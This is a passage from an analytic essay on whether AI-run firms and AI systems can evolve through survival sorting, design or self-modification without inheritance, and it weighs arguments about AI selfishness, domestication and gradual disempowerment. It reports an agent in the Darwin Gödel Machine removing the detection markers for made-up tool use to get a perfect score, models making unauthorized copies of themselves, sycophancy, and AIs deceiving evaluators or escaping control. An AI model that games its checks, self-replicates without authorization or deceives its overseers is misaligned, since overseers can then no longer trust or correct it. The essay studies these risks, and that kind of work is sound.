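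Outside money can also keep a failing business open. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Andon Market, an AI-run shop in San Francisco, opened in April and was still trading in August. In September it was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). It will probably close the shop when it decides it has learned enough, whether or not the shop is profitable.

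Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent built on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café had taken $5,700 in sales by May and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Slashdot mentions the one clear bankruptcy, that of an AI-run vending machine. Journalists had talked its agent into giving away all its stock. Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Together with the three businesses that Skyfall AI bought, these examples number fewer than forty.

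Some of these businesses may not keep a trait long enough for failure to sort firms by it. The shop's agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The café's agent reordered supplies because earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory. If a firm's strictness or thrift depends on what its agent currently remembers, those traits may change before the firm runs out of money.

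Unlike the other examples, the platform iLands has figures on how many agents run out of money. Its agents look for paid work and must cover their own computing costs. *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"* (Hannasdotter, 2026) reports that the platform had over 89,000 agents in early October, by the company's count. In September, 173 had been deactivated because they had run out of money.

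The 173 failures amount to about two in every thousand agents, too few to change the population much. If half the agents had some trait and all the failures were among the other half, the trait's share would rise from 50% to 50.1%. New arrivals could easily have changed the mix more. The agents are also individuals rather than organizations, and being put to rest may not be permanent.

Platforms of this kind could still produce the missing records. Polsia, on which AI agents run companies, has raised $30 million, according to *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026). The open-source project *Automaton* is designed for agents that also pay for their own computing and replicate. If such platforms saved each business's opening instructions, its parent, if any, and the date and cause of its closure, researchers could measure both sorting and inheritance.

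## How design and self-modification can replace inheritance

A firm with no recorded parent can start with a complex design if its founder is good at designing firms. A firm that never has offspring can also become complex if its agents repeatedly change how it works and keep the changes that help. Either way, an industry could fill with complex, well-adapted organizations even though none of them ever copied another.

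### Designs that arrive finished

In the earlier example of 40 yes-or-no questions, founders answered at random and had almost no chance of getting them all right. Suppose instead that founders know the business and get each answer right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 40 right is then 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, so about 15 of 1,000 new firms will open with the complete design. Specifying that design takes 40 bits. The founders' knowledge supplies 34 of them, and the failure of the other firms has to supply only the remaining 6. Yudkowsky assumes a similar split when he estimates that bankruptcy contributes a handful of bits to a corporation's design.

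How common the complete design becomes then depends heavily on how accurate the designers are. Suppose complete firms have a 95% chance of surviving each year, all others have an 80% chance, and founders replace every firm that closes. If founders get 90% of the answers right, the complete design settles at 6% of the population. At 96% accuracy it settles at about half, and at 99% it reaches 89%.

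In the Price equation, these newcomers need a separate term, like the entry term in the productivity studies. If they make up a fraction m of the later population and have an average trait of z̄ₙ, the change is

Δz̄ = (1 − m)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄ + m(z̄ₙ − z̄)

Suppose 1,000 firms have 20 right answers on average, and the 200 that close average 17. The 800 survivors then average 20.75. If skilled founders open 200 new firms that average 36, the population's average rises by 3.8, to 23.8. Failure accounts for 0.6 of the rise, and the newcomers' designs account for 3.2.

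### One firm that keeps improving

Suppose a single firm starts with random answers, about 20 of the 40 right, and is never copied. Each week its agents change one randomly chosen answer, keeping the change if results improve and reversing it if they don't. The firm will take 144 weeks on average to get all 40 right (40/20 + 40/19 + … + 40/1). If it had started with 30 right, it would have needed an average of 117 trials, the same number as the owner who made altered copies. The arithmetic is the same whether the better version is a new firm or the old one after a change.

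If 1,000 firms do this, and 80% of them survive each year regardless of their answers, the average number of right answers rises from 20 to 34.6 after one year, 38.6 after two and 39.6 after three. In the first year, the covariance is zero because firms fail at random. The transmission term is 0.8 × 14.6, or 11.7, and dividing it by the average survival of 0.8 gives the whole rise of 14.6.

The firm has to last long enough. With an 80% chance of surviving each year, it has a 54% chance of lasting 144 weeks, but if its agents tried only one change a year, it would almost certainly close before they had tried enough of them. The agents also have to be able to tell whether a change helped. The example assumes they can, but this is often hard in a business.

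The firm also has to retain what it learns. If each right answer has a 1% chance per week of reverting to the wrong one, as the lateness policy did at the AI-run shop in San Francisco, the firm levels off at about 29 right answers, however long it operates. Designs that are worthless until complete are no easier for this firm to find than for a line of altered copies, unless its agents can plan several changes together.

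### Whether lasting counts as evolving

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether things that last without reproducing can evolve by natural selection. Biologists had usually assessed fitness by counting offspring, but Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, proposed that they can assess it by how well lineages persist. Bouchard's best-known example is the quaking aspen, which Papale (2021) examines in detail in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*. An aspen grows new trunks from underground runners, so what looks like a forest may be one plant with a shared root system. Such a plant can be thousands of years old, and the largest known one covers more than 100 acres. It has succeeded by growing and lasting, and on Bouchard's account, a single persisting thing like this can be a lineage.

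Bourrat (2014), in *From survivors to replicators*, used simulations to argue that selection can occur among "survivors", individuals that have neither offspring nor heredity. In more complex versions of the simulations, reproduction and heredity appear as adaptations. In Papale's summary, a mutation first lets an individual produce offspring that cannot reproduce, so the line soon ends. Once offspring inherit the ability to reproduce, the population can maintain its size and adapt further. A long-lived AI-run firm would take the same step if it began to open subsidiaries that could open their own subsidiaries.

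W. Ford Doolittle and colleagues propose instead that what persists is a process, which can remain stable while the lineages that carry it out change. Their slogan is "it's the song, not the singer", where the song is the process. They start from holobionts, which are animals or plants together with all their microbes. A holobiont can have so many parents that it resembles none of them in particular. In a firm, the song might be the routine for checking invoices, which could continue for years while the owner repeatedly replaces the AI model that performs it.

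Samir Okasha takes the stricter view that only things that reproduce can be full units of selection. Okasha calls differential persistence "weak selection" and considers it a fundamentally different process. The usual argument for requiring reproduction is that parents help cause their offspring's traits, so the effects of selection in one generation carry over to the next.

Papale agrees with Bouchard that natural selection doesn't require reproduction but finds a serious gap in the argument. Natural selection can explain how common a trait is (a distribution explanation) and how a new adaptation came to exist (an origin explanation). Persistence supports distribution explanations but has trouble with origin explanations, because a population that only loses members will probably die out before any member accumulates enough useful mutations. The aspen example doesn't fill this gap, because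 a grove adapts through reproduction on a smaller scale, when some of its trunks multiply faster than others and pass on their differences.

In the weekly-change example, the 20 extra right answers came from the agents' trials, and the firm's survival only gave the agents time to run them. Persistence alone can explain why an adaptation still exists, but explaining how it arose requires a source of changes and a way to keep the good ones. One could also treat each week's instructions as the parent of the next week's. Okasha's condition would then hold for the versions of the instructions, although the firm has no offspring.

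### Memory without parents

*Populations without Reproduction* (Charbonneau 2014) separates reproduction into making new individuals and passing on traits, and argues that a population can do both without any individual having a parent. Papale develops this into two conditions. A population has "regeneration" if any process of multiplication maintains its numbers. It has "memory" if its present mix of traits depends on its past mix, so that the effects of selection last. Memory and differences in fitness are enough for selection to change the mix. If the population also has regeneration, selection can produce adaptations.

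Charbonneau imagines a machine that synthesizes bacteria, exposes them to a harsh environment, records which types do well and uses the record to synthesize the next batch. Improvements accumulate even though no bacterium has a parent. A platform for AI-run firms could work similarly.

Suppose the platform opens 1,000 firms with random answers to the 40 questions and closes them all after a year. It then opens 1,000 new firms, which have the right answer to each question as often as the better half of the old firms did, and repeats the cycle. The average rises from 20 right answers to 22.5 in the second batch, 25 in the third and 32 in the sixth. By then a typical firm is better than the best of the original 1,000, which had about 30. No new firm resembles any particular old one, so Godfrey-Smith's comparison of parents with random pairs would find no inheritance.

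Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reply that none of the biological cases Charbonneau and Papale rely on shows complex adaptation without parents. One case is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau argues that prions have no parents because the cell's ordinary machinery makes the proteins. Zhang and Li answer that this machinery makes only normal proteins, and that a new prion forms when an existing prion, its parent, makes one of them misfold.

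The reply is convincing about prions, but Zhang and Li limit their conclusion to biology and leave cultural evolution open. The platform example shows that pooled records can take the place of parents for firms, but only if someone keeps the records and uses them to design new firms.

### Traits have to outlast the selection

All the earlier calculations of survival sorting assumed that a firm keeps its traits for life. Hannan and Freeman built organizational ecology on a weaker version of this assumption, which they called structural inertia. They argued that organizations can change, but usually more slowly than their surroundings, so much of the adaptation comes from failure and replacement. They also argued that selection produces inertia, because customers and investors favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, which requires stable routines.

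To see how much inertia sorting needs, suppose again that firms with a useful trait have a 95% chance of surviving the year and others have an 80% chance. This time, a fraction of the surviving firms rewrite their instructions each year, and a rewritten firm has a 1% chance of ending up with the trait, whether or not it had the trait before. The table shows the share of firms expected to have the trait in the long run, in a cohort large enough not to run out of firms.

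| Firms rewritten each year | Average time between rewrites | Long-run share with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 100% |
| 1% | 100 years | 94% |
| 5% | 20 years | 69% |
| 10% | 10 years | 38% |
| 20% | 5 years | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.2% |
| 100% | 1 year | 1.0% |

A rare trait spreads only if (1 − r) × 0.95/0.80 is greater than 1, where r is the fraction of firms rewritten each year. This means r must be below 15.8%, or an average of one rewrite per firm every 6.3 years. If firms rewrite themselves much more often than that, the trait stays about as rare as the rewriting makes it, even though it still helps every firm that has it.

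AI-run firms could easily rewrite themselves every week. Sorting on any particular instruction would then nearly stop, but it could continue on whatever lasts longer, such as a firm's method of rewriting itself. Suppose every firm rewrites itself once a year. Ten of the 1,000 firms use a method that produces the useful trait half the time, while the other 990 use one that produces it 1% of the time. The first group has an average yearly survival rate of 87.5% and the second 80.15%. Half the surviving firms would use the better method after 52 years, about twice as long as the trait itself would have taken to reach half if firms had kept it for life. In the Price equation, the method has a positive covariance with survival and no transmission loss, although the instructions it produces keep changing.

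A firm may also change the method it uses to rewrite itself. Sorting would then depend on something more durable, perhaps the goal its agents use to judge each change. If every firm gets that goal from the same supplier, sorting will have no lasting differences between firms to act on.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews a biological model called "survival of the flattest", in which a type with moderate fitness can beat a fitter one if mutations harm it less. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this prediction. Among firms that rewrite their instructions carelessly, the same kind of selection would favour instructions that still work after a bad edit over ones that work slightly better but break easily. It would also favour firms that edit less, and so bring back some of the inertia that Hannan and Freeman described.

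### A race between selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of three ways to adapt. Each individual in their model chooses action a with probability f and otherwise chooses action b. In every generation the environment rewards a with probability p and otherwise rewards b, and only individuals that chose the rewarded action leave offspring, m of them each. All individuals face the same outcome at once, so a lineage that always chooses a dies out the first time the environment rewards b. The long-run growth rate is

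log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals p. The growth a lineage loses by having the wrong f is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's odds and its own.

The environment then changes permanently from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still have f = 0.4. Under "Darwinian" evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, so the rare lineage has to outgrow the others. Under "Lamarckian" evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and passes on what it has learned. Under "agent-directed" evolution, the badly adapted lineage first generates one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian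 case.

The next table gives the average number of generations, across 200,000 simulated histories, for the population's growth loss to fall to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Remaining growth loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

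Selection is slow mostly because the good behaviour starts out rare. Lo and Zhao prove that the waiting time grows like log(1/q₀)/Δ, where q₀ is the starting share of the adapted lineage and Δ is its growth advantage, here 0.081 per generation. With a starting share of one in 10,000, the wait is about 114 generations. If the share were zero, selection could never produce the new behaviour, while learning would still take the population from 0.40 to 0.58 in 22 generations. These gains accumulate without selection, and the same rule would describe a single firm that revised itself 22 times.

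In the long run, the growth loss shrinks at a rate of 2Δ per generation under Darwinian evolution and −2 log(1 − λ) under Lamarckian evolution, where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes. Search adds an amount that depends on the number of variants and the difficulty of the problem. Learning is faster in the long run only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), or 7.8% in this example. At 5% it would be slower in the long run, but it would still cut the loss to 1% in about 45 generations because it would not depend on a rare lineage growing first.

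Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so their Darwinian population, like the 1,000 firms with exact copying, can't build a new behaviour. This puts it at a disadvantage to the learners, which always move towards the right answer. The gap between 145 generations and 22 is therefore not an estimate of how much faster self-modification is than cumulative selection.

Learning also weakens sorting in the model. As the badly adapted lineage improves, the other lineage loses its advantage. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, the logarithm of the adapted lineage's odds is expected to rise by a total of only about 0.43 over all future generations. In a typical history, its odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 and then stay there. The behaviour it started with becomes nearly universal, but almost all of those who have it descend from the other lineage.

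### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. The agent moves towards it as quickly as it would towards the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving. Extra variants only get it to the wrong target sooner. They mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up tool use.

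Selection in the model still depends on actual reproduction, so the lineage with the right behaviour eventually takes over. This correction can be very slow if the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.55 where 0.60 is best, the right lineage has a growth advantage of about 0.005 per generation and would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Bankruptcy could similarly check firms whose agents misjudge their own changes, but it would favour whatever behaviour helps firms survive, which may not be what their owners or the public wanted.

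### Programs that design their successors

In Harris's model, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, which defines the program's fitness. Harris arranges all possible programs in an endless tree that never leads back to an earlier program. A program may differ greatly from its parent in a single step, so the second term of the Price equation can be large. DNA mutations usually lower fitness, whereas a designed change could raise or lower it by a lot.

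Average fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", the average growth per generation of its line of descendants. Suppose program A multiplies its share of computing by 1.5, but each of its successors multiplies that share by only 0.9. Program B and all its successors multiply theirs by 1.1. A's line is larger for two generations, but B's overtakes it in the third and stays ahead. Selection therefore favours programs that are good at designing successors, even over programs that grow faster themselves.

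To guarantee improvement, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average converges on the highest fitness that any line can reach or approach, and almost every program ends up close to it. A weaker condition would require only that each program have some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, but average fitness could then rise and fall forever.

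Locked copies preserve each gain while the other programs redesign themselves. In the long run, nearly all programs in the model are locked copies. Self-design supplies the new variants, but the guarantee depends on exact inheritance. A single firm could get some of the same protection without offspring by saving its last working instructions and restoring them when a change fails.

High fitness does not guarantee that a program is useful to people. Harris shows that the expected usefulness of the population settles at the level typical of the fittest programs, provided that average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. A good average offers little protection if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. If a program's fitness increases with both its real ability and its deception of human evaluators, selection favours both.

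Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs cannot adjust their design strategy to what other AIs or humans do. AI-run firms would communicate and make such adjustments. Their income would also depend partly on the judgment of customers, whom they may be able to deceive.

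## Which arguments about AI-run organizations require inheritance

Founders' designs and agents' own revisions can do much of what inheritance does, so an argument about the future of AI-run organizations may use the language of evolution without requiring that any firm copy another. To check whether an argument requires inheritance, one can write down its premises and look for a step that would fail if every new firm started from scratch. Most of these arguments conclude that the surviving organizations will share some simple property, that selfish or uncontrollable traits will spread and grow stronger, or that competition will push institutions away from human interests.

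### Survivors with coherent goals

Arbel and colleagues want the law to punish and reward AI agents directly, which is hard when agents copy themselves, merge and vanish. Their proposed firm, the A-corp, gives the law a single target. The firm owns the property, and an AI can act in its name only with the firm's digital key or limited permissions from a key holder. Fines can then influence the firm's behaviour if the firm as a whole pursues a fairly stable set of goals.

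They expect foresight to produce much of this coherence. An agent that is trying to book a flight to Istanbul has good reason not to give full powers to a copy that is trying to book one to Copenhagen. But agents can misjudge one another's goals, or even their own, and at that point Arbel and colleagues rely on selection:

1. AI agents can achieve nothing without resources, especially computing power.
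2. When AIs with conflicting goals hold full powers in one A-corp, each hurries to spend the money before the other does.
3. An A-corp that runs out of money stops operating.
4. The A-corps that remain will therefore be those whose controlling agents share their goals.

The argument needs only survival sorting, because none of its steps involves a new A-corp, let alone a copy of an old one. One round of bankruptcies in a closed cohort would be enough, whether the survivors had organized themselves well through skill or luck.

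It has two hidden premises. One is that some A-corps are coherent at the start, which is needed because failure only removes firms and can't create a property that none of them has. This premise seems safe, because a key holder that never shares its powers has no rival inside the firm, so at least the simplest A-corps will be coherent. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a firm gives up the efficiency of many agents working in parallel, but bankruptcy doesn't remove a small firm that covers its costs. Many coherent survivors could therefore be firms that attempt very little, like the businesses in Andon Labs' test that lost money slowly because they did almost nothing.

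The other hidden premise is that new firms don't arrive fast enough to cancel most of the effect of sorting. Suppose incoherent A-corps last three months on average and coherent ones last five years, so that their yearly failure rates are 4 and 0.2. In a stable population, the odds that a firm is coherent are 20 times as high as among new firms. A growing population contains more young firms, so failure has had less time to remove the incoherent ones. If the population grows at a continuous rate g per year, the odds are only (g + 4)/(g + 0.2) times as high as among new firms.

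| Coherent share of new A-corps | Share of all A-corps, stable population | Population doubles every year | Population doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 37% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 84% | 69% |

Arbel and colleagues expect millions of AI agents to spread through the economy very soon, so the early years may resemble the right-hand columns. They also expect registration costs and start-up capital to discourage AIs from opening an A-corp for every task. During a boom, these costs would help by slowing growth. In a stable population, they would change the mix only if they deterred badly organized founders more than other founders.

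Part of the legal problem would remain even if a high share of surviving A-corps were coherent. In a stable population of 1,000 A-corps where 10% of new ones are coherent, about 1,240 incoherent A-corps open and fail every year. Each can harm people before its money runs out, and after that it can't pay damages.

Arbel and colleagues add that selection will work "at higher levels of abstraction". They say developers will build models that are less likely to ruin an A-corp, users will discover which models manage one well, and AIs will learn from the failures of others. These processes would raise the coherent share of new firms, which has a large effect in the table, but they work through design and learning, which may or may not involve copying a particular firm.

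Arbel and colleagues go beyond survival sorting in the same article when they say they expect AIs to develop goals that concern their own A-corp, because A-corps run by such AIs will work better and outcompete the rest. Sorting can make these AIs more common if they already exist and their goals last. But if developers fix a model's goals during training, bankruptcies will change only how many firms rent each model. For AIs to become more attached to their firms than any AI is now, someone would have to base new AIs on the successful ones.

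### Selfishness as a product of selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, concludes that evolutionary forces could give the most influential future AI agents selfish tendencies. In this argument, selfish behaviour is behaviour that promotes an agent's own survival and spread at the expense of others. Hendrycks makes two main claims, that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. Written out with the steps between them, the argument runs:

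1. Competition weakens the measures that humans take to keep AI safe.
2. AI designs then survive and spread according to how well they compete.
3. Selfish designs compete better, because AI development lacks the special conditions under which evolution favours altruism.
4. *New designs take their traits from the successful ones, with changes, so selfishness can build up over many rounds.*

The fourth step requires inheritance, but whether the argument needs that step depends on how much selfishness it predicts. Suppose we rate 1,000 AI-run firms from 0 to 10 by how far they put their own growth ahead of the interests of customers and owners. If the most selfish firm starts at 3, the failure of less selfish firms can raise the average to at most 3. An average of 8 would require new variants, which could come from altered copies, designers or firms that revise themselves.

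Hendrycks also describes a feedback loop in which selfish AIs take control from humans and so make room for more selfish behaviour. This could happen inside one long-lived organization, without any offspring. But its agents would already have to be selfish, so the loop doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that the whole argument depends on.

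### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish two scenarios by how selection happens. In a breeder scenario, humans choose the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. One of their examples is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races appeared, although no one had set out to produce them.

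Both scenarios include reproduction, so neither describes a closed cohort of firms, which no new firms join. The two can occur together in an industry where new firms replace failed ones and inherit instructions from other firms. Owners may choose which firm's instructions to copy, as breeders choose which animals to mate, while bankruptcies depend on the combined effect of customers, suppliers and rivals, which nobody planned.

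*Evolvable AI* supports its warning with several arguments, summarized in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release on the article, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. One is that humans and AIs draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert some that people need to survive. This argument requires reproduction, because the danger comes from growing numbers, but it doesn't require selection, since a system that copied itself perfectly forever would also use up resources.

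Another argument is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for traits that evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Sorting explains part of this. Suppose 100 AI-run firms cheat their customers, and 20 of them hide it well. A regulator closes 90% of the obvious cheats and 10% of the hidden ones, which leaves 8 obvious cheats and 18 hidden ones. The hidden share has risen from 20% to 69%, so the next inspection will find a smaller fraction of the remaining cheats.

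But there are two fewer hidden cheats than before, and none has become better at hiding. Their number can rise only if founders open more such firms or existing firms change. Resistant bacteria are dangerous because they multiply after the drug has killed their competitors, and their descendants can become even more resistant. The warning that evasion will keep improving therefore requires inheritance or some substitute for it, but the warning that crude enforcement leaves behind the best-hidden offenders does not.

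The argument about intelligence depends much more on a correlation between ability and uncontrollability than on inheritance. Livestock breeders mostly selected traits that had no effect on their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help an AI deceive people and escape control. In the terms of the Price equation, success covaries positively with ability, and ability covaries positively with uncontrollability. If abler designs are also harder to control, developers could produce less controllable systems even by designing each one from scratch.

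Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that greater ability does not always make a system harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to escape control however well it plays. An agent that runs a firm can send money, hire people and open accounts, so the chess example is weak evidence about whether greater ability would make such an agent harder to control.

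### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that selection can act on AIs but deny that it will make them selfish. Selection favours whatever helps an organism survive and leave offspring, unless breeders control reproduction, in which case it favours whatever the breeders want. Dog breeders have usually killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding, and most dogs are now safe companions. Companies, regulators and consumers likewise prefer AIs that are helpful and obedient.

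*Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the popular version published in Human Progress, uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

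*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that selection for usefulness gives AI no desire to dominate. It predicts that AI will instead become servile and cause a different kind of harm. Domestication can hurt users even when it produces exactly the behavior they reward. A chatbot that always agrees may encourage delusions, and the article links such encouragement to cases of psychosis and suicide.

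The domestication argument, like the argument it opposes, needs inheritance if it relies on breeding, because breeders can't shape a population whose offspring don't resemble the parents they chose. The breeders must also select for the right trait. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the experimenters' program controlled all copying, so the agents were domesticated by Boudry's standard. But the program copied the most profitable agents, and accuracy in the token market fell to 10%, although nobody had wanted wrong answers.

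Boudry could reply that a real owner would notice and start copying accurate agents instead. That seems right wherever customers check the work. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields checking is impossible or nobody does it, and that most real AI systems already have token costs or limits. Where work goes unchecked, an owner might keep copying the cheapest agents for years.

For AI-run firms, control over closure matters as well as control over reproduction. The test of domestication does not apply to a closed cohort, because nothing in it reproduces, but owners who can close any firm that misbehaves can still sort against misconduct. If firms close only when they run out of money, sorting favours solvency, whatever the owners prefer.

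### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry criticized *Evolvable AI* in an essay, and Quillette published a version of it in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In July, *PNAS*, which had published *Evolvable AI*, ran a condensed version as a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the letter there in *Reply to Boudry*. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They disagree about how close such evolution is and whether human selection is protecting us in the meantime.

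*Evolvable AI* had objected that control over copying is no longer centralized. Anyone can modify an AI model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was when thousands of farmers with different tastes produced medieval crop varieties, and that having many different selectors should make it less likely that all AIs end up with the same selfish character.

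This reply works if the selectors want different things. Dog owners differ about size, coat and temperament, but owners of competing firms nearly all want profit. Thousands of separate decisions to copy the most profitable firm would push an industry in one direction, much as a single breeder would. Boudry classes such cases as breeding for human purposes and blames the humans for the resulting harm, as one would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette. That settles who is responsible, but the copied traits would still spread through the industry.

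Boudry and his critics also disagree about testing, and the critics have the stronger argument. Müller and colleagues argue that humans will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, since they knew nothing of genes until recently. But exact copying strengthens the critics' argument. A breeder who overlooked a rare defect in a dog risked one bad litter, whereas an undetected defect in instructions that owners have copied to 10,000 firms could appear in all of them on the same day.

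The most important disagreement for AI-run firms is about deception. Boudry argues that real deception requires a locus of interest, something whose future spread depends on whether the deception succeeds. On this view, a moth with misleading wing patterns is deceptive because the patterns help its genes spread, but a language model isn't, because nothing about its future depends on whether a user believes a particular answer. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face pressure to survive.

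A firm does face that pressure. If its agents mislead customers and customers keep paying, the firm stays open, and in a population with inheritance its instructions are more likely to appear in new firms. Boudry's condition would then hold for the firm even if it never held for the model. Customers would lose money with or without inheritance, but survival sorting alone would provide only part of the feedback Boudry describes, because deception would affect how long a firm lasted but not how many successors it founded.

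Boudry also says that a drive for self-preservation must come either from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Selection would take far longer than any AI-run firm has existed, but someone could program the drive with one line of instructions, such as "keep this business open". Yudkowsky's point that corporations lack the conditions for complex adaptation therefore offers little reassurance about this drive, because a trait this simple doesn't have to build up step by step.

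Müller and colleagues base their timing estimate on evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. They cite one study in which systems did so without being explicitly prompted to, and another in which models exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies of themselves. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities. The studies show that AIs can reproduce, but not that the copies differ in heritable ways or that selection acts on them.

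If some AIs did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller and colleagues worry more about a single irreversible disaster and invoke the precautionary principle. The history of computer viruses supports Boudry only if early failures are small enough to learn from.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a checklist for assessing AI systems. It covers whether a system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in a heritable form, whether it can vary them, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it has access to outside systems such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots. They would also require developers to keep lineage records and forbid AIs to deploy themselves without supervision. These measures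 would be good at detecting cumulative selection but could miss survival sorting altogether, because an industry whose firms never copy one another would fail the test for a lineage even while bankruptcies changed which firms remained.

### Danger without a selfish agent

Ramsey and Tao (2026) reject the usual emphasis on selfish AIs in the title of their article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues, who cite them among those warning of uncontrolled AI evolution, provide an example that fits the title. The agents in the token market collected fees and gave useless answers, which looks selfish, but none was pursuing its own interest.

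If a trait can do harm without a selfish motive, arguments about AI-run firms can skip the hardest step in Hendrycks's reasoning, explaining how selection would build a selfish agent. They still need to show that a harmful trait happens to go together with lasting longer or leaving more copies. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two similar correlations that arose in training. Models that learned to write insecure code became misaligned in many other ways, and models trained to win human approval became sycophantic at the expense of accuracy. Neither case involved competing firms, but they suggest that harmful correlations between traits may be common and hard to foresee.

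Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model a danger that requires reproduction among machines but not among firms. Profit-maximizing firms use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of more AI. Machines whose programs distort production in favour of machines can then displace machines that produce efficiently. The distortion spreads because machines help to make their successors, so firms in the model could lose control of what they produce even if no firm ever founded another. Ely and Szentes find that how far market competition can prevent this depends crucially on the transparency of AI.

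### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a bleak conclusion without any sudden seizure of power by AI. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, summarize it as a description of how growing reliance on AI may gradually erode human influence. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
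2. AI can take over more and more of these roles at lower cost.
3. Competition penalizes institutions that keep people in them.
4. Institutions will therefore need people less and pay less attention to their interests.

The third step doesn't specify whether competition changes institutions through failure, imitation or deliberate adjustment. If half of 100 firms leave 80% of decisions to people and the other half leave 20%, the average is 50%. The table shows three ways competition could lower that average.

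| Process | What happens | Firms left | Average share of decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 of the firms that rely on people close | 60 | 30% |
| Imitation | The same 40 close, and owners replace them with copies of firms that rely on AI | 100 | 26% |
| Adjustment | No firm closes, but 40 managers cut the human share from 80% to 20% | 100 | 26% |

The last two rows end with the same mix of firms, although the adjustment row involves no failure, no copying of a whole firm and no selection. Managers could make these changes because they had seen a rival go bankrupt, because a consultant had recommended it or because AI was cheaper. Competition can have a strong effect even when hardly any firms fail, because the threat of failure is enough to change what managers do.

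Deliberate adjustment is probably the most important of the three mechanisms, as change within plants was in the American factory records. Failure can't push the human share below the lowest level already present in any organization, which is 20% in the example, but managers could reduce it to zero. Failure is an even less plausible mechanism for governments, because there are only about 200 states and few disappear in a generation. However, states constantly copy one another's policies and revise their own.

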